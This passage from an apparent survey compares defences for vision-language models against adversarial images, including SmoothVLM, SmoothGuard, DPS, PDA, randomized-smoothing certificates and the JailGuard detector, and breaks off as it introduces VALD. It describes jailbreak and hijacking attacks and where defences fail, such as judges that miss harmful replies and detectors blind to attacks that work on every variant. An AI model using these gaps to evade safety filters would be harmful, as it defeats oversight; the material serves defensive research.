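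One experiment used 300 pictures on which patch attacks had succeeded, and altered pixels only inside the patch. It changed randomly chosen pixels in three ways: masking turned them black, swapping interchanged their red, green and blue values, and replacement gave them random colours. Masking worked most consistently. With enough pixels blacked out, the attack success rate fell from 100% to about 5%. An attacker can give a patch any colours, but its effect evidently depends on most of its pixels staying intact.

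An operator doesn't know where a patch is, so SmoothVLM alters the whole picture:

1. Make between 2 and 10 copies and alter a random 5% to 20% of the pixels in each, normally by masking.
2. Let the multimodal model answer for every copy.
3. Have a separate language model, Vicuna-30B, judge whether each answer achieves the attacker's goal.
4. Take the majority verdict and return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with it.

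Voting on a yes-or-no verdict avoids the problem of differing wording, but in the experiments the judge reaches that verdict by comparing each answer with the text the attacker wanted. A real operator wouldn't have that text and would need a more general test for suspicious answers, which would make its own errors. The voting rule also returns an attacked answer if the majority verdict is that the attack succeeded, although a refusal would make more sense.

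Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of patch on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. One made the model's internal vectors for the picture resemble those for a different picture, such as one of a bomb, while the other pushed the model directly towards harmful text. SmoothVLM reduced the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 5%. Protection was much weaker with few copies and only 5% of the pixels altered, and swapping colours worked less well than masking or replacement. Using more copies also helped when a picture contained two patches.

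Preventing the attacker's answer doesn't guarantee a good description, so the researchers also compared the defended answers with those for the original, unpatched pictures. They report that SmoothVLM recovered the original content in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases. On MiniGPT-4, a few lightly altered copies often stopped the attack without restoring the right description.

The paper tested only even numbers of copies, so ties can occur. Its formula for the chance of a successful defence counts a tie as a success, but its pseudocode counts one as a successful attack. If each of ten copies independently resists the attack with probability 0.7, the defence succeeds 95% of the time under the formula but 85% under the pseudocode.

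Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still vulnerable to small perturbations spread over the whole picture. It also struggles with plain writing in the picture. In *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it with ten copies and a 20% alteration rate on misleading pictures that had already fooled the undefended model. Most of these pictures contained false written labels. On average, the attacks still succeeded 91% of the time on Qwen-VL-Plus, 76% on GPT-4o-Mini and 88% on Gemini-1.5-Flash. A written word, like a picture of a dog, stays recognisable with a fifth of its pixels missing, so voting across masked copies preserves a false label in large letters along with any other robust content.

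### SmoothGuard: choosing from the largest group of answers

SmoothGuard, which Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, published in October 2025, replaces the judge with a measure of similarity between answers. It works as follows:

1. Make nine copies of the picture with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount, usually small. Keep one unaltered copy to preserve quality on harmless inputs.
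2. Collect the model's ten answers and convert each to a vector with RoBERTa, a language model that places texts of similar meaning close together.
3. Divide the vectors into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest group centre and then recomputes the centres.
4. Return the answer closest to the centre of the larger group.

The method doesn't require knowledge of the attacker's goal, but it does assume that noise defeats the attack on most copies. If the noise fails more often than it works, the larger group of answers will contain the attacker's answer.

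Su and colleagues tested jailbreaks with unsafe requests from MM-SafetyBench, which pairs such requests with images. They replaced its images with a single adversarial image, optimised in advance to weaken the model's refusals whatever the request. They used LlamaGuard-7B, a safety classifier, to judge which replies were harmful.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate over seven categories of request fell from 41.4% to 23.5%. The benefit varied widely by category, with success falling from 51.3% to 16.9% on requests about fraud but only from 54.1% to 45.9% on sexual content. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average fell from 3.5% to 1.8%, but this is weak evidence about the defence because the attack rarely worked on that model even without it.

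All the tests used ten copies and none compared them with a single noisy copy, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the noise and how much from the grouping. Su and colleagues designed the method for audio as well but tested it only on images.

### DPS: letting cropped views advise

Cropping can remove an attack if the attack occupies one part of the picture. It can also remove the object that the question is about, so votes based on cropped views are unreliable. DPS (Defense through Partial-Perception Supervision), which Zhou and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, uses the answers from cropped views as advice instead of counting them as votes.

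The model first describes three crops of the picture and answers the question for each. One crop is the centre of the picture at half size, another is a random region, and the third is meant to isolate the main object. GPT-4o-Mini makes the third crop by finding any text and cutting it out. The model then receives the whole picture again, with a written summary of the three answers, and gives its final answer.

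In one example, a photograph of an Abyssinian cat has text added that calls it a Somali, and the undefended model repeats the false label. Two of the crops lead to the answer "Abyssinian", while the third shows only fur and doesn't settle the breed. Given these results, the model corrects its answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that this works because a model's answer is less certain when a picture has been attacked. In their examples, a misleading hint changed the answer for an attacked picture but not for a clean one.

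On the misleading pictures described above, DPS reduced the average attack success rate to 31% on Qwen-VL-Plus and to 39% on both GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash. It also did far better than the smoothing methods from the previous section. On the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 87% and 75% of attacks still succeeded after total-variation minimisation on two sets of pictures with false labels, compared with 25% and 30% with DPS.

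Part of this success comes from the layout of the pictures. In one of the two sets, the false sentence is at the top, where a crop of the centre will normally miss it. With only the centre crop, 33% of these attacks succeeded on Qwen-VL-Plus, almost the same as the 30% with all three crops. The cat question offers only two breeds. If the other questions in that set also have only two options, guessing would reduce the success rate from 100% to 50%, close to the 49% that DPS achieved on Gemini.

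The evidence is inconsistent on whether more crops help. In one experiment with random crops, the attack success rate was 55% with one crop, 30% with two, three or four, and 25% with five. In another experiment on the same pictures, the rate was slightly higher with three random crops (47%) than with one (44%).

For jailbreaks, DPS also warns the model in the prompt to avoid harmful topics. The attacks' average success rates were then 27% on Qwen-VL-Plus, 5% on GPT-4o-Mini and 8% on Gemini-1.5-Flash. With the warning but no crops, the rates were 38%, 6% and 12%, so nearly all of the reduction on GPT-4o-Mini came from the warning. Adding a text-only language model to check the final answer reduced all three rates to 4–5%.

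### Why do two tests of DPS disagree?

Chen and colleagues included DPS in their comparison with SmoothShift and found almost no protection. Their results at 4/255 are CIDEr scores for COCO and percentage accuracy for the rest:

| Model and test set | Attack, no defence | Attack, DPS |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 14.95 | 13.99 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA | 10.92 | 11.98 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 | 30.34 | 30.68 |
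| Qwen3.5-4B, TextVQA | 4.36 | 6.72 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, VQAv2 | 14.58 | 24.04 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, TextVQA | 18.28 | 17.56 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, VQAv2 | 34.14 | 31.30 |

Only Qwen3.5-4B on VQAv2 improved substantially. LLaVA's captions became slightly worse. Caption style does not explain the decline, because DPS still scored above 100 on unperturbed COCO pictures.

The two studies used very different attacks. Most of the misleading pictures in Zhou and colleagues' tests contain readable text in one place, which a crop can leave out. Chen and colleagues used APGD, which can change every pixel, so every crop contains part of the perturbation. Zhou and colleagues say that attacks that survive cropping are the most common cause of failure. Their own attacks were also designed to produce particular wrong answers or harmful replies, whereas the APGD attacks were untargeted.

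Zhou and colleagues ran one test with optimised pixel noise, on jailbreaks. With DPS, the attacks succeeded 19%, 4% and 10% of the time on the three commercial models, compared with 25%, 4% and 13% for the warning without crops. The crops therefore lowered success rates by between zero and six percentage points. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 43% of these attacks still succeeded with DPS. The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest, because the original evidence for DPS against optimised noise was already weak.

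The models differed too. DPS needs a model that can weigh written reports against the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B is smaller and older than the commercial systems in the original tests. That requirement could explain the gain on Qwen3.5-4B, a much newer model, but InternVL3.5-4B is also recent and did slightly worse with the defence than without it.

The final step of DPS may be another reason. Cropping and resizing a picture changes how its pixels line up with the encoder's patch grid, so Chen and colleagues' own findings about shifts suggest that the crops might have produced better answers than the full picture. DPS passes those answers on only as text, and the model then processes the full attacked picture again, with the perturbation intact and aligned. If a strong attack has made the model confident in a wrong answer, a few sentences of text may not be enough to change it. Scoring the crop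 answers separately would test this explanation.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), a third comparison, also reports uneven results for perturbations computed on one model and tried on five. On COCO pictures, attack success rates were 0% to 58% under DPS, depending on the model, and at most 1% under SmoothVLM. DPS is a reasonable choice against misleading text that a crop can exclude, but these results give little reason to rely on it against perturbations that cover the picture.

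### PDA: varying the question instead of the picture

An attacker usually computes a perturbation for one question. Xu and colleagues' method, PDA (Paraphrase–Decomposition–Aggregation), published in April 2026, leaves the picture unchanged and asks about it in other ways. For a question about a photograph, it

1. has a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write five versions of the question;
2. splits each version into three simpler questions about individual visual facts, such as whether an object is present or where it is;
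3. puts all fifteen questions to the multimodal model;
4. has the language model combine each set of three answers into one, then takes the majority of the resulting five.

GPT-4.1-mini does not receive the image, so the perturbation cannot affect the questions it generates. In one example, the attacked model chooses "jeans" over "t-shirt" as the main object. PDA's questions are about which item is more prominent, which part of the body it covers and what type of garment it is, and the answers indicate the t-shirt.

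Under a PGD attack at 2/255, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 44.5% to 75.4% on VQAv2 and from 24.8% to 57.0% on ImageNet-D. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 59.3% to 78.7% and from 32.0% to 56.6% on the same datasets. Captions improved much less. On COCO, PDA raised the 7B model's CLIPScore, a CLIP-based similarity measure, from 0.753 to 0.774, recovering about a fifth of the loss from the undefended model's score of 0.858 on clean images.

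The benefit depends on how much the new questions differ from the original. SemanticSmooth, an earlier defence for text models, also paraphrases the prompt and votes over ten versions. With it, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 45.2% on VQAv2, almost the same as without a defence. Xu and colleagues also tested a lower-compute form of PDA with freer paraphrases, which may change how the options are worded as long as the same one stays correct. For example, "t-shirt or jeans" can become "upper wear or lower wear". In that experiment, a simple vote raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 47.2% to 58.4%. Slight rewording seems to leave most of the errors the same across versions, while asking for different evidence can make them differ. On ImageNet-D, however, the lower-compute form reached 57.0%, the same as the full method, so splitting the question brought no extra benefit there.

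These gains may be smaller under a stronger attack. At 8/255, Malik and colleagues' heavier attack left their version of LLaVA-1.5 with 0% on VQAv2, whereas Xu and colleagues' attack left undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B with 39%, which PDA raised to 72%. If the encoder has lost all the relevant information, rewording the question cannot recover it.

Xu and colleagues also tested three closed model families on pictures attacked through LLaVA. PDA raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 81% to 90% for GPT-5, from 82% to 88% for Claude and from 76% to 86% for Gemini. Without those models' scores on the clean pictures, it is unclear how much of the gain is recovery from the attack, since splitting a hard question into easier ones can also help on ordinary pictures.

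Because PDA changes only the text, an operator can combine it with random alterations to the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70% on VQAv2 with random alterations alone, 75% with PDA alone and 80% with both. On ImageNet-D, it scored 55%, 57% and 67% respectively. The combination probably helps because the two methods fail on partly different pictures, which is necessary for voting to work.

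## Can randomisation guarantee the answer?

The tests of randomised copies show how often a vote survives particular attacks, but a stronger attack might still defeat it. For one kind of noise, a proof shows that no perturbation below a certain size can change the majority answer, whatever the attacker knows. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the version of this proof that most later work builds on. This version applies to classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list.

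### How the proof works

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to every colour value of a picture, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. If one label is more likely than all the others together, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the leading label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 becomes about 2. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below R can change the majority label. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

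The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the picture. After a small perturbation, the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the classifier receives nearly the same mix of copies. To find how many votes an attacker could remove, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that gives the leading label with probability p around the original picture. The one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. That boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre for a share p of the cloud to lie on the near side. The label keeps its majority until the perturbation moves the centre to the boundary, and any real classifier with the same p tolerates a perturbation at least as large.

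The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's design, so it holds for a network of any size. This is the largest radius that can be proved from p alone, because any longer perturbation would change the majority label of some classifier with the same p.

The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer. If the classifier mislabels a picture under noise, the wrong label may still have a large certified radius. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy pictures to avoid this, which the operator of a finished multimodal model can't do without changing the weights.

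### How large is the guaranteed region?

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses a first set of 100 noisy copies to identify the leading label, then a second, larger set to compute a lower bound on p. The probability that this bound is too high is at most α. If the bound is no more than one half, the system abstains.

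In the best case, all n copies in the second set agree. If p were below α^(1/n), n agreeing copies would occur with a probability of less than α, so α^(1/n) can serve as the lower bound. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, this gives:

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

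Ten copies, about as many as SmoothVLM and SmoothGuard use, would guarantee almost nothing even if they all produced the same answer. Going from 100 copies to 100,000 multiplies the guaranteed radius by only about 2.5.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2, nearly thirteen times the largest radius in the table. Even changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step a digital image allows, produces a length of 1.5, which also exceeds that radius. More noise would enlarge the radius, but certifying a length of 12.2 would take a σ of about 3.2, even if all 100,000 noisy copies gave the same answer. Noise with a σ more than three times the range from black to white would make the picture unrecognisable.

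The guarantee is more useful against changes to a few values. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one value by the full 255 levels, or a thousand values by 8 levels each. But a sticker is usually far too large for the guarantee to cover. One that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value by half the range has a length of 43.

Cohen and colleagues measured the share of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that received the right label with at least a given certified radius. The share was 49% for a radius of 0.5, 37% for 1.0, 19% for 2.0 and 12% for 3.0. They used the best noise level for each radius and 100,000 copies of each picture.

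An attacker can also exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly shorter than the radius may leave the correct label with barely more than half of the votes. A limited sample can't confirm such a narrow majority, so the system will often abstain, which protects the user from a wrong label but leaves them without an answer.

### Turning free text into classes

Free text has no natural classes. If every wording counted as its own class, the number of classes would grow exponentially with the length of the answer, and equivalent answers would split the vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, September 2025) proposes adding a judge, usually another language model, to sort the answers into classes, and describes three ways to do this.

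For content moderation, the judge labels each reply harmful or harmless. The certificate covers the majority label, not the wording of any reply. For robots, the classes are the available commands, such as opening the gripper or moving the base forward, and the judge only has to correct typing errors. For general questions, the judge compares each new answer with the ones already stored. If it finds an equivalent answer, that answer gains a vote; otherwise, the new answer starts its own group. The system returns the stored answer with the most votes.

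The judge makes mistakes, which affect the count. Suppose there are only two classes and the judge puts an answer in the wrong one with probability ε, whichever class it belongs to. If p is the true share of the leading class and q the share according to the judge, then

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In practice, q is the lower bound from the sample, and the corrected p goes into the formula for the radius. With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, the correction gives p = 0.944. This is higher than q because random errors take more votes from the larger class than they add to it.

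The correction requires ε to be below one half. Seferis and colleagues prove that if nothing more is known about ε, q is a valid lower bound. Using q is also safer when ε is a rough estimate, because overestimating ε makes the certified radius too large. For example, with q = 0.90, an assumed error rate of 0.10 would give p = 1 and an infinite radius.

The assumption that the judge errs at the same rate in both directions is demanding. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful replies but never flags a harmless one. If it calls 55% of the replies harmless, only about 44% really are, and the system has certified the wrong majority. An attacker would have good reason to look for harmful replies that the judge tends to miss. Seferis and colleagues call the extension to more than two classes straightforward, but their proof covers only two.

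They also claim that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough, with minimal loss. Their approximation for the average certified radius, as a fraction of what unlimited samples would give, is

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where z is 3.29 for a failure probability of 0.001. This assumes that p is above 0.7 for nearly all inputs. The fraction is 46% for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000.

Seferis and colleagues tested the approximation on LLaVA-1.6 with σ = 0.5. They used harmful requests from earlier work on image jailbreaks, and the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 judged the replies. On average, the radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000, close to the prediction. The certified accuracy, the share of cases certified at a given radius, fell by around 15%. Halving the radius is not a small loss, but it may be acceptable when each copy requires a full run of a language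 model. One of the four requests they show in detail could not be certified because the model gave mostly harmful replies under noise.

If the noise was applied to colour values between 0 and 1, the largest radius these settings can certify with 10,000 copies is 1.6. Jailbreak studies often allow changes of up to 16/255 per colour value, which can put a 224 by 224 picture at a distance of 24 from the original. The method makes certificates possible for generated text, but they don't cover typical jailbreak images.

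### New questions and altered text

Each certificate holds for one picture and one question, so a new question normally requires a new set of model runs. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to reuse earlier computation when CLIP serves as a classifier. CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors of written class descriptions, such as "a picture of a ship", so rewording the descriptions creates a new classifier that needs its own certificate.

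The incremental method starts from a certificate for an earlier wording and checks how often the new wording changes the label on 10,000 noisy copies of the picture. If ζ is an upper bound on the disagreement rate, the new radius is σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ). This formula was used only when the two wordings disagreed on less than 1% of copies, which happened for about 30% of pictures at noise level σ = 0.25. For one version of CLIP on ImageNet, certification was at most 1.7 times faster, and slightly slower at the highest noise level.

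Storing the picture vectors worked much better. They don't depend on the wording, so CLIP can compare 100,000 stored vectors with the new descriptions and get exactly the same certificate as a fresh run. This was about 46 times faster but took hundreds of megabytes per picture. Fitting a normal distribution to the vectors and sampling from it avoided that storage and was 137 times faster. However, this method has no proof, and some of the radii were too large. Lowering the estimate of p by 1% almost always corrected this in the tests.

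A multimodal language model would gain less from stored vectors, because its language model, usually the larger part, would still have to process the vectors again for each new question. Nirala and colleagues measured distances after CLIP's colour normalisation, so their radii aren't comparable with those above. They report that CLIP's robustness in the original image space is quite limited.

Defending against an attacker who can change both the text and the picture requires a different guarantee. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, consider a safety filter that labels a combination of text and picture as safe or unsafe. Certifying each part separately isn't enough. Suppose the filter labels 70% of noisy copies "unsafe", and the worst permitted change to either part lowers that share by 15 percentage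 points. Either change alone leaves a majority of 55%, but both together could leave only 40%.

Delattre and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case for both changes at once. For every noisy text–picture pair, they take the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the pair is after the attack than before it. In the worst case, the filter correctly labels only pairs whose ratio is below some threshold, because the attack makes these pairs rarer. A pair's ratio is the product of the ratios for its text and its picture, so a single threshold applies to both. Because the picture noise varies continuously, exactly one threshold matches the measured share of votes. This gives a certified radius for the picture that holds even if the attacker also changes up to a chosen number of text tokens.

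A safety filter doesn't have to wait for a majority before it flags an input. If it flags anything for which the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a threshold τ, the radius for changes to the picture alone becomes

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$$

With p = 0.9, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 1.28σ to 2.56σ, but the filter would also flag more harmless inputs. The certificate covers only the decision to flag, not a written answer.

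### Certifying the encoder's features

Feature-space smoothing, introduced in January 2026, avoids the problem of classes by moving the guarantee to the vision encoder. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the encoder's feature vectors over noisy copies of the picture instead of counting answers. They define a score

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{average cosine similarity between noisy and clean features}\right)$$

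Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, so s is close to 1 if noise barely affects the features. The score takes the place of the vote share p in the proof. For a perturbation δ shorter than σΦ⁻¹(s), the similarity between the averaged features of the attacked picture and the original features of the clean one is at least

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

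With σ = 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.8 under noise, s is 0.9. A perturbation of length 0.25 then leaves a similarity of at least 0.57, and one of length 0.5 leaves at least 0.22.

Ordinary encoders work poorly on noisy pictures, so Xia and colleagues added a small network that removes noise before the encoder and another that adjusts the features afterwards, leaving the encoder's weights unchanged. The table shows their results at σ = 0.5, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture. The radius is the length up to which the similarity is guaranteed to stay at 0.5 or above. The last two columns give the share of pictures with that guarantee when the added networks are used.

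| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with added networks | Guaranteed at length 0.25 | Guaranteed at length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

These radii are no larger than those for classifiers. A similarity of 0.5 also corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which allows a considerable change in meaning.

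When the final decision depends only on cosine similarity, a bound on the features can be converted into a bound on the answer. Xia and colleagues did this for pictures from 50 ImageNet classes and got an average certified radius of 0.82 with CLIP and 1.14 with SigLIP 2, compared with 0.83 and 1.23 for ordinary randomised smoothing. When they matched COCO photographs to captions, the average radius for the top match was only 0.100 with CLIP and 0.141 with SigLIP 2, even at the best of three noise levels. Many captions are so similar that a small shift in the features can change which one fits best, and a model that writes its own captions has to make equally fine distinctions.

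There is no certificate for such a model's answer. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not cover open-ended text. Their certified figures also concern the single vector that summarises the whole picture, while LLaVA's language model works with hundreds of patch vectors. Jain and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, certification suits individual components such as encoders but remains difficult for the complete path from picture to generated text.

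Xia and colleagues instead tested the full models experimentally, averaging the features of only eight noisy copies. The attacks changed pixel values by up to 16/255 to make the model describe a different picture, and the attacker had access to the encoder and the added networks. Under the attack that most damaged the undefended model, LLaVA-1.5-7B described 1 of 100 pictures correctly without the defence and 65 with it, while the attack success rate fell from 94% to 6%. In a classification test with 500 pictures, the full defence raised accuracy from 3.8% to 87.2%, and smoothing without the added networks raised it to 70.4%. When the attacks could change pixel values by up to 32/255, the full defence raised accuracy only from 3.6% to 35.2%.

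This protection is strong in experiments, but the proof doesn't explain it. Changing every pixel value in a 224 by 224 picture by 16/255 produces a change about 90 times as long as CLIP's average certified radius at the noise level used in these tests.

### What SmoothVLM's guarantee assumes

Sun and colleagues describe SmoothVLM, which takes a majority vote over masked copies, as a certifiable defence against patches. Their guarantee starts from an assumption about the attack: if at least a fraction k of the patch's pixels are black, the attack fails with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Masking the rest of the picture may lower that probability by up to μ. If the defence blacks out each pixel with probability m, a single copy of a picture with a patch of M pixels resists the attack with probability

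$$a \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon-\mu)\,\Pr\left[\text{at least } kM \text{ of the } M \text{ patch pixels are black}\right]$$

The chance that most copies resist then follows from the majority-vote formula.

If a patch of 30 by 30 pixels stops working once 10% of it is black, 15% masking blacks out enough of the patch in nearly every copy. With ε at 0.10 and μ at 0.05, each copy resists the patch at least 85% of the time, and a majority of nine copies resists it at least 99.4% of the time. With 5% masking, hardly any copy reaches the 10% threshold, so the guarantee is practically zero.

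Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier and any perturbation within the radius, but Sun and colleagues' result holds only for patches that masking disrupts. The evidence that real patches behave this way comes from experiments with two kinds of attack. The guarantee wouldn't cover small perturbations spread over the whole picture or a new patch designed to survive masking, and it doesn't cover whether the answer is right.

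Sun and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 5% under masking, but that doesn't establish the assumption either, because it is an average over many patches. The guarantee requires a small ε for the particular patch in the picture, and a few patches may work on nearly every copy.

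## How can altered copies reveal an attack?

Altered copies can also be used to detect attacks. A slight blur rarely changes the model's answer about a harmless picture, but it often changes the answer about an attacked one. A detector measures how much the answer changes and flags the picture if the change exceeds a threshold. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks below were not designed to evade the detector.

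### Feature squeezing

The idea comes from image classifiers. Xu, Evans and Qi (2018), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran a classifier on a picture and on simplified versions of it, made by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing the pixels. A classifier gives a probability for every label, so the two sets of probabilities are easy to compare:

$$d(x) = \max_i \sum_k \big|\,p_k(x) - p_k(s_i(x))\,\big|$$

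Here s_i(x) is the i-th simplified version and p_k is the probability of label k. The score runs from 0 to 2. If simplifying a clean picture changes the prediction from 90% cat and 10% dog to 85% cat and 15% dog, the score is 0.1. If simplifying an attacked picture of a cat changes the prediction from 10% cat and 90% dog to 70% cat and 30% dog, the score is 1.2. The operator uses harmless pictures to set the threshold, based on how many false alarms are acceptable.

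Detecting an attack requires less of the alteration than correcting the answer by vote does. An alteration that changes one wrong answer into another doesn't help the vote, but the change still exposes the attack.

When a model writes free text, a detector needs a way to measure how much the answers differ in meaning.

### JailGuard: measuring disagreement between answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JAILGUARD*, proposed a widely used measure, which they revised for a journal in 2025. Their detector, JailGuard, covers both text and images. It targets jailbreaks and hijacking attacks, which make a model carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. For each input, it

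1. makes N altered variants, eight in the standard setting;
2. lets the model answer each variant and converts the answers to vectors;
3. computes the cosine similarity S_ij between every pair of answers;
4. divides each row of this table by its sum, which gives a distribution Q_i showing how strongly answer i resembles each of the answers;
5. compares every pair of rows using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions;
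6. flags the input if any divergence reaches a threshold θ.

The divergence between rows i and j is

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

It is zero if the rows are identical. The researchers set θ at 0.02 for text inputs to GPT-3.5 and 0.025 for image inputs to MiniGPT-4.

#### An example with three answers

Suppose three variants of a picture produce the answers "a dog on a beach", "a dog by the sea" and "a red fire hydrant". The two dog answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the hydrant answer. Each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the rows are

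| Answer | Similarities | Sum | Row after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 1, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.455, 0.409, 0.136 |
| Dog by the sea | 0.9, 1, 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.409, 0.455, 0.136 |
| Red fire hydrant | 0.3, 0.3, 1 | 1.6 | 0.188, 0.188, 0.625 |

The rows for the two dog answers are nearly the same, and their divergence is only 0.005. Between the hydrant row and the beach row, it is

$$0.188\ln\frac{0.188}{0.455} + 0.188\ln\frac{0.188}{0.409} + 0.625\ln\frac{0.625}{0.136} \approx 0.64$$

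This is about 25 times the image threshold, so JailGuard flags the picture. If all three answers had described a dog, with a similarity of 0.9 between each pair, no divergence would have exceeded 0.004.

Because the rule uses the largest divergence, a single odd answer is enough to flag an input. If seven answers agree at 0.9 and one outlier is at 0.3, the largest divergence is still 0.40, whereas a majority vote would ignore the outlier. JailGuard is therefore sensitive to attacks that fail on only one or two variants, but one badly chosen alteration can cause a false alarm.

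The rule misses an attack when every variant gets the same kind of answer. If the attack fails on all of them, the model may refuse each time, and the refusals will resemble one another. JailGuard therefore flags any input for which every answer contains a known refusal phrase. If the attack succeeds on all of them, the answers also agree but contain no refusal phrase, so the attack goes undetected.

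#### Choosing the alterations

Zhang and colleagues built eighteen alterations, which they call mutators. Eight work on text, and six of those replace, insert or delete random characters, add punctuation, swap words for synonyms, or translate the prompt into a random language and back. The other two make changes at five times the normal rate in sentences full of words that recur in the prompt. Jailbreak prompts often repeat the name and rules of an invented character, so these sentences are likely to matter to the attack.

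The ten image mutators flip the picture horizontally or vertically, rotate it by up to 180 degrees, crop and resize it, cover a small area in black, invert its brighter values, turn it grey, blur it, change its colours, or reduce its colour levels.

No single mutator worked best against every attack. Replacing words with synonyms, for example, gave the best results against instructions simply inserted into a text but did poorly against long jailbreak templates. The researchers used 70% of their dataset to search for a good combination. The resulting default for images blurs a copy with probability 0.45, rotates it with probability 0.34 and reduces its colour levels with probability 0.21.

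#### How well does it detect attacks?

With these defaults, JailGuard classified 86.14% of text inputs and 82.90% of image inputs correctly. The image dataset contained 600 harmless inputs, 200 jailbreaks with perturbed images and 200 attacks with writing in the image. A detector that never flagged anything would have classified 60% of this dataset correctly. The other methods tested scored 12 to 21 percentage points below JailGuard on images.

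These tests included only attacks that had already succeeded against the undefended model, which was MiniGPT-4 in the image tests. Zhang and colleagues caution that the settings are specific to each model and recommend retuning them before use.

In an independent comparison from December 2025, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* tested JailGuard on two newer models, with equal numbers of harmless inputs and jailbreak attempts. The jailbreaks included text-only prompts as well as images. The last column gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

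| Model | Attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 86.0% | 35.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.1% | 51.9% | 56.1% | 44.0% |

On Qwen, harmless inputs tended to produce more disagreement than attacks did, for several reasons. Qwen resisted some adversarial images and refused the request on most variants, so its answers hardly varied. JailGuard missed these attempts, but the model was safe anyway. Other prompts jailbroke Qwen on variant after variant, and missing those is a real failure of the detector.

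Rotation caused many of the false alarms. VizWiz, one of the harmless datasets, contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and rotating a photograph can change the model's answer. With the default probabilities, about 96% of pictures have at least one rotated copy among their eight, and one different answer is enough to trigger a flag.

The paper that makes this comparison also introduces a rival detector, which uses the model's internal vectors and scores far better, so the researchers had a stake in the result. But their explanation of the false alarms follows directly from JailGuard's design. The results for Qwen suggest that the method needs retuning before use on a new model, and probably shouldn't include large rotations.

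### VALD: checking the encoder before the answers

JailGuard has to question the model about every copy before it can reach a verdict. The method in Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, published in February 2026, first looks for instability in the vision encoder, where the check needs far less computation. VALD is meant for attacks that cause false descriptions, and it tries to recover the right one:

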